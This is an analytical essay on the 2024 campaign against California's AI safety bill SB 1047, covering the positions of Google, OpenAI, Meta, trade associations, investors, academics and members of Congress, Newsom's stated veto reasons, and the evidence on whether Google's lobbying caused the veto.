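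SB 53 had also been in force for less than a year, and it requires far less of developers than SB 1047 would have. It mandates no audits and caps penalties at $1 million. Google's warning would look strong if companies had left California over such a law, but their staying is little evidence of how they would have responded to a duty of care and penalties in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The November 2026 recommendations would provide a better test if the legislature adopts them, because developers would then face mandatory testing and the state could shut down their models.

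## The other opponents and Newsom's veto

Trade associations had been fighting SB 1047 for about three months before Google appeared among its opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, lists as opponents only Chamber of Progress, a technology lobby group, and the coalition led by CalChamber. By September the opponents also included AI companies, venture capitalists, professors and eight Democratic members of Congress, and their objections varied.

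### Who opposed the bill, and why

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, set out the company's argument about open models in a June letter to Wiener, according to The Markup. Microsoft was officially neutral, though one of its lobbyists told Lovely that the company would prefer a national law.

OpenAI took no public position until mid-August. In its letter to Wiener of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies had the expertise to manage chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. It accepted state regulation of deepfakes and bias in hiring. The argument about specialists had been stronger a week earlier, because the bill still included a Frontier Model Division that would have needed to hire them.

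The trade associations mainly complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its uses. In a letter on 6 September, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of itself and 13 other groups, including TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the National Venture Capital Association. It quoted Newsom's warning from May about what could happen "if we chase a shiny object".

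Chamber of Progress had announced another letter on 28 August in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). In it, NetChoice (2024), Chamber of Progress and six other groups called the harms "entirely theoretical", because nobody had yet misused a general-purpose model to cause mass casualties. That was true, but a law meant to prevent the first such catastrophe has to be passed before it happens.

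Investors and founders presented themselves as defenders of small companies. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" and weaken American leadership in AI. By then Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, was circulating a letter that more than 130 founders signed. The founders warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. This was misleading, because the perjury clause punished lying to the state rather than failing to foresee misuse, and legislators later removed it. Few start-ups could have afforded to train a covered model. Their better argument was that they build on open models published by larger companies, and the bill might have left them fewer to choose from.

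Some academics had the same worry about universities. Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* on 6 August that students and researchers needed open models because they had far less data and computing power than large companies. CalChamber publicised her commentary alongside a statement from researchers at seven University of California campuses and two other universities, who doubted that anyone could forecast AI risks or assess dangerous capabilities scientifically. Li also had a business interest, as Lovely pointed out, because Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed her billion-dollar start-up, which *Fortune* did not mention. Academic opinion was divided, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill.

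Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, was the leading opponent in Congress. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. Legislators amended it the same day. On 19 August the committee's Democrats acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems". Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

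### Google's place in the associations

Google had ties to several of these groups. It was a member of TechNet, which by April 2025 listed Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, on its Executive Council. Chamber of Progress represents Google, according to The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*. Google also paid CCIA $7 million in the summer of 2024, though mainly for a campaign on another subject.

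These ties do not prove that Google wrote or approved any particular letter. Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, and in late August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. TechNet still signed the 6 September request for a veto. Google opposed the bill in its own name, so it probably agreed with the associations' conclusion but may not have shared all their reasons.

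### The split among AI companies

Anthropic's support was cautious. Amodei wrote that some parts of the amended bill still seemed "concerning or ambiguous", according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that the company neither formally supported nor opposed the final text. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also developing large models, backed the bill but described the decision as a "tough call".

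On 9 September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting the bill. Tech.co counted 113 signatories, while Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported around 120. Among them were 37 current employees of companies that opposed the bill, according to a *San Francisco Standard* count cited by Tech.co: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some signed anonymously. Other signatories included Hinton, formerly of Google, and Rob Keele, xAI's head of legal.

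The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Some of them were well placed to judge whether this was practical, so their view counts against the claim that the bill required the impossible. But their statement did not address whether the bill's penalties were fair or whether courts could apply its standards predictably. The 19 self-selected people also cannot speak for Google DeepMind's staff as a whole.

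### Newsom's reasons

The table compares the objections in Newsom's veto message with the arguments of Google and the trade associations. "Absent" means absent from Google's published statements and from press accounts of its position.

| Newsom's objection | Google in its own name | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|
| Size and cost are poor thresholds for regulation | Absent | Shared: CalChamber said that they made the bill both too broad and too narrow |
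| The bill took no account of where a model is deployed | Partly shared: Google reportedly wanted rules for people who misuse AI | Partly shared: CalChamber wanted to regulate "implementation and uses" |
| The bill could create a false sense of security | Absent | Partly shared: CalChamber warned that cheaper models would go "unchecked" |
| Rules need an empirical basis | Absent | Partly shared: NetChoice's coalition called the harms theoretical, which Newsom did not |
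| The bill could hold back innovation | Shared | Shared |

Newsom's objections to the thresholds and to a false sense of security both rested on his claim that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, or more so. That is possible, because a model trained only on biological data could be cheap and still help someone design a pathogen. But this is a reason to regulate more models, or to choose them by what they can do, and either change could have affected the small developers whom opponents wanted to protect. Newsom later accepted the same computing threshold in SB 53.

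Critics doubted that anyone really opposed SB 1047 for neglecting small models. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, put the number of such opponents at zero. That was an exaggeration, because CalChamber had made nearly the same complaint to Newsom three weeks before the veto, though it was not asking him to regulate small models.

Newsom also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. As a result, he wrote, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill would indeed have covered a large model offered only for summarising emails. But such a model may also be able to explain how to attack a power grid, and the bill was meant to address that ability. Rules about deployment work better for problems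 such as biased hiring tools, where an identifiable business chooses how to use the model, than for terrorism, because terrorists would be unlikely to comply.

Newsom wanted an "empirical trajectory analysis", apparently a study of how AI systems were developing and what they would soon be able to do. In the same message, he wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and called for safety protocols. SB 1047's testing and record-keeping duties would have produced some of the evidence he wanted. He also stressed adaptability but did not mention that the bill let the state revise its computing thresholds.

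Newsom largely rejected the opponents' argument for federal primacy. He accepted that California might have to act without Congress. He also disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, which was close to what OpenAI had argued five weeks earlier. He praised the US AI Safety Institute for its work on guidance but did not suggest leaving the whole subject to federal agencies.

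Newsom did not mention open models or complain that developers would be liable for other people's misuse. He wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", which resembles CalChamber's language about holding bad actors accountable, but he did not say whether a careless developer would count as one.

### Reactions to the veto

Wiener thought Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other, since they implied that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also said he would have welcomed Newsom's input while there was still time to change the bill. This complaint is fair for the thresholds in particular, because the bill had selected models by computing power since before its first committee hearing.

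Newsom had praised the other AI bills that reached him as guided by accountability, fairness and transparency. TheZvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that transparency and accountability were central to SB 1047 too.

Google thanked Newsom on the day of the veto for helping California "continue to lead in building responsible AI tools", according to Axios. Google did not repeat its specific objections to the bill in the statement. OpenAI offered to work with the state on deepfakes, child safety and AI literacy, similar to the narrower lawmaking it had recommended in August.

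After the veto, Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academia, "not big tech", to dominate. But Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that had campaigned for the bill, called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies".

### Did Google cause the veto?

Newsom's reasons for the veto are weak evidence that Google influenced him. The clearest concern he shared with Google was innovation, which nearly every opponent raised. He was also already warning about over-regulation in May, before Google appeared among the bill's opponents. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom believed even smart regulations got in the way of moving fast (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024). He may have vetoed the bill because of that belief rather than Google's influence.

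Newsom's veto message praised guidance intended to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". CalChamber's August summary of Lofgren's letter used the same words for the kind of AI governance she supported. The shared wording suggests a different influence on the veto message, and Newsom's staff may well have read her letter or an account of it.

Lovely reported that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* described Google as a major donor to Lofgren and two other House Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Neither connection shows that Google shaped Lofgren's letter, and she had her own reasons to take an interest in the bill, since her committee has jurisdiction over AI.

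Google also had access to the governor. That August it agreed to help finance a fund for local newsrooms and an AI accelerator, and so avoided legislation that would have made it pay news publishers. Open Markets Institute's *Google Refines its 50-State Lobby Strategy As Tech Fight Moves to States*, written by a critic of the company, describes this as a side deal with Newsom and the legislature. There is no public evidence that SB 1047 was part of the negotiations.

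Other opponents had closer personal ties to Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired his confidant Jason Kinney as a lobbyist, according to Transformer. Astral Codex Ten credited the veto mainly to the investor Ron Conway, a major donor who had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 campaign to remove Newsom from office. It suggested that Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other prominent technology investors, had also swayed Newsom. The post mentions Google only as one of the companies that opposed the bill. The post's sources had supported the bill and were partly guessing, but they had good reason to name Google if they thought it had been decisive.

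Google's lobbying figures look more incriminating at first. The company reported $10.7 million in payments to influence state government from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. Its previous record for a quarter was $1.3 million, according to CalMatters (2024). CalMatters (2025) found that Google spent more on lobbying in California in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined.

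But Google's third-quarter filing covered more than 30 bills and did not break down the spending by bill. Of the $10.7 million, $7 million went to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for journalism, and they spent almost all of their lobbying budgets that quarter on advertising firms. That leaves about $950,000 for the rest of Google's lobbying, including SB 1047, which is more than three times its quarterly average of $261,000 in the first half of the year. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that money was spent on SB 1047.

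Wiener called Google a leading voice against SB 1047, but he did not think it had lobbied the legislature especially hard. He said its efforts were "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mainly online and on social media. Google gave $107,500 to the campaigns of 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while Newsom was considering the bill. The legislature had already voted on the bill, and Newsom received none of the money.

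Google probably helped make a veto easier by adding a large California employer to the opposition, but the public evidence does not show that it changed Newsom's mind. Drafts of the veto message, or records of whom his staff met in September, might show whether it did. California does not require companies to disclose which offices their lobbyists visit, or which lobbyist worked on which bill.
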